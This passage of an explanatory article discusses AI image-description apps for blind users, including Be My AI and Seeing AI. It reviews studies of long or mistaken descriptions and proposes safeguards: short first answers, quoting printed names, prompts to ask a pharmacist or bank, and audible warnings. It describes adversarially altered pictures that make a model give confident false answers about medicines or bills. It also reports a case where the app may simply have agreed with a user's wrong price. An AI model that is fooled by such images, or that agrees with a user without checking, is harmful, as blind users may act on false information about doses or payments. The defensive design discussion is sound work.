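At an ordinary speaking pace, 160 words take about a minute, though many people set their screen readers to talk faster. The descriptions are long partly because Be My AI describes the whole picture before the user can ask anything, which six of the 11 participants considered a critical limitation. One woman only wanted to find her keys. Another was looking for her TV remote and would have preferred to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so that she could take the next photo sooner. Yuehan Qiao, one of the researchers, told Robinson (2026) that in urgent situations, sorting through an answer can "not only delay action but also create safety concerns".

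Long answers also didn't reliably help participants notice mistakes. One participant rejected a February 2024 expiry date for a bag of salad because she knew the salad couldn't be that old. But a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. Participants judged most of their conversations successful, but anyone who believed a false answer would have counted it as a success.

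Some participants tried to check answers by asking for more detail. One woman asked separately about the size, surface and air bubbles of her bread dough, and called this "the only way" to be sure the answer was entirely correct. But such follow-up questions are a weak check when the picture has been altered.

Another participant heard that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90, and asked whether the price was really $69.99. The app agreed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had read the price again or was just agreeing with him. An app could encourage users to ask "What is the price?" instead, so they don't supply the answer they expect.

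### Short answers with more detail on request

One compromise is to give a short description first and more detail if the user wants it. Alex Katsarakes recommends this for online pictures in *Beyond Alt Text* (2025), an opinion article published by the American Foundation for the Blind. Several participants in the Maryland study also wanted an overview before the details. They could type requests such as "less detail", but Be My AI had no way to save the preference. The study didn't test a finished version of this design, though Seeing AI's "more info" button already works in much the same way.

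A short first description may leave out the detail that would expose an attack, and a user who is satisfied with it won't ask for more. In the Maryland study, users stopped after the first description in 38 of the 363 everyday conversations.

But a clue can be short. "Choose the Air Jordans" has as many words as "Choose the left pair", but it also tells the listener what the model has mistaken the shoes for. An app could require every recommendation, however short, to name the thing it is about. If a woman knew that her box contained Roaccutane, "Yes, Natalben is safe" would alert her to the mistake, while "Yes, it's safe" would not. This is an untested inference.

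To make the first description more relevant, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles gave Gemini questions that blind people had previously asked about similar photos, such as how much sodium a product contains. In a test on 92 photos, judged by researchers rather than blind users, the descriptions answered the user's real question in 76% of cases, compared with 63% without the earlier questions.

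Focusing a description on the user's likely question could help or hinder an attacker. The descriptions of food gave more attention to expiry dates and cooking instructions, and printed text is fairly resistant to small perturbations. But a focused description may leave out an odd background detail that would have made the listener suspicious.

### Quoting the print before interpreting it

The same paper reproduces what appear to be the 2025 instructions for Be My AI's model. The instructions required the model to copy text word for word if the user asked. In the Maryland study, people asked the app to read specific text in about a fifth of their everyday conversations with it.

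An app could do this without being asked. It could begin an answer about a medicine with the exact name and strength on the package, then discuss whether the medicine is safe. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could work, but they didn't propose it, and none of these studies tested it with blind users or on altered pictures.

Quoting the printed text first might make the model's judgment more accurate, as well as help the user catch a mistake. What a language model writes next depends on what it has already written, so copying "Roaccutane" correctly could steer the rest of the answer towards the right drug. If it didn't, the user would still hear the printed name and could look it up.

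The app should quote only the name, dose, date or amount that matters to the question, because reading out a whole package would bring back the problem of long answers. It should also make clear where the quotation ends, for example by starting the next sentence with "This probably means".

Quoting would not help with a false sticker or a changed digit, and on a blurred label a model may invent plausible text.

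### Prompts to ask a person about medicine or money

The instructions in the 2025 paper also required the model to suggest the "Call a volunteer" button whenever it was uncertain about its answer. This rule is sensible for blurred photos but weak for altered pictures, because a successful perturbation usually produces an answer with no sign of doubt.

The app would avoid this weakness if its prompt depended on the subject, suggesting a human check for every question about a dose, an allergy or a payment, however clear the picture seemed. Be My AI already does something similar for some questions. When several Maryland participants asked for advice about medicines, it referred them to professionals.

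The app should use the user's question as well as the picture to decide when to show the prompt. An attacker can make a bill resemble a party invitation, but normally can't change a question such as "Which account do I pay?" A rule based only on the picture might therefore miss the image that most needs checking.

The prompt also has to suggest someone the user is allowed to ask and is willing to share the information with. Given Be My Eyes' rules on private information, a general volunteer is the wrong person to ask about a bank letter. The app could suggest a trusted group member, the bank or, for medicines, a pharmacist, who can also check the prescription without relying on the picture.

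Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues identified a need for ways to check high-stakes answers, but neither they nor the other researchers cited here tested whether prompts to check an answer change what blind people do. People who hear the same prompt every day may learn to skip it, so the app should probably save it for questions where a mistake could cause serious harm.

### Warnings that people can hear

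A red border or warning symbol is useless to a blind person if the screen reader doesn't announce it, as happened in the scam that caught Tim Utzig. Be My Eyes addresses a similar problem in its terms of service by putting two asterisks around bold passages so that screen reader users know which words are emphasised.

In an app, a separate pop-up warning might interrupt the description or go unheard while the description is playing. Putting the warning in the description is probably safer, because the user can replay it or read it on a Braille display. The warning should come before the claim it concerns, since some users will stop listening once they have heard what they wanted.

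The warning should also be rare and specific. Be My AI's instructions in 2025 were to begin the first description with a noun phrase where that sounded natural, which lets the listener hear the picture's subject almost at once. A general reminder before every description that AI makes mistakes would delay the subject without identifying which answers to doubt. A better warning would be "The name on this box may be wrong. Ask a pharmacist before taking it." No study here tested the wording or position of such warnings with blind users.

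The app could also state where a picture came from. For a photo taken in the app, it could say "You took this photo just now", and for a shared file, "This picture came from outside the app, and someone may have changed it." The wording should refer only to the picture, because a listener could easily take "verified photo" to mean that the description is correct. Repeating the notice for every shared picture would soon be tiresome, so the notice may work best alongside the prompts about medicine and money, or when someone asks whether to trust a seller or a stranger. This suggestion is also untested. Katsarakes proposes that platforms label AI-written descriptions, but such a label wouldn't show whether anyone had altered the picture.

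Katsarakes also wants users to be able to report errors. Be My AI has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at the end of a chat, but ratings are a poor way to detect attacks because someone who believed a false description would probably rate it highly. Eight of the Maryland participants gave the app positive feedback in the laboratory, including one who hadn't found the door using its answers alone.

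Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could spread retractions of false AI claims they discover. A description service could do this privately by sending a correction to everyone who had asked about a picture that later turned out to be altered. It would need to keep enough information to match the picture with those users, which conflicts with their wish for privacy. Be My Eyes keeps conversations for at most 30 days, so it would also have to send any correction within that time.
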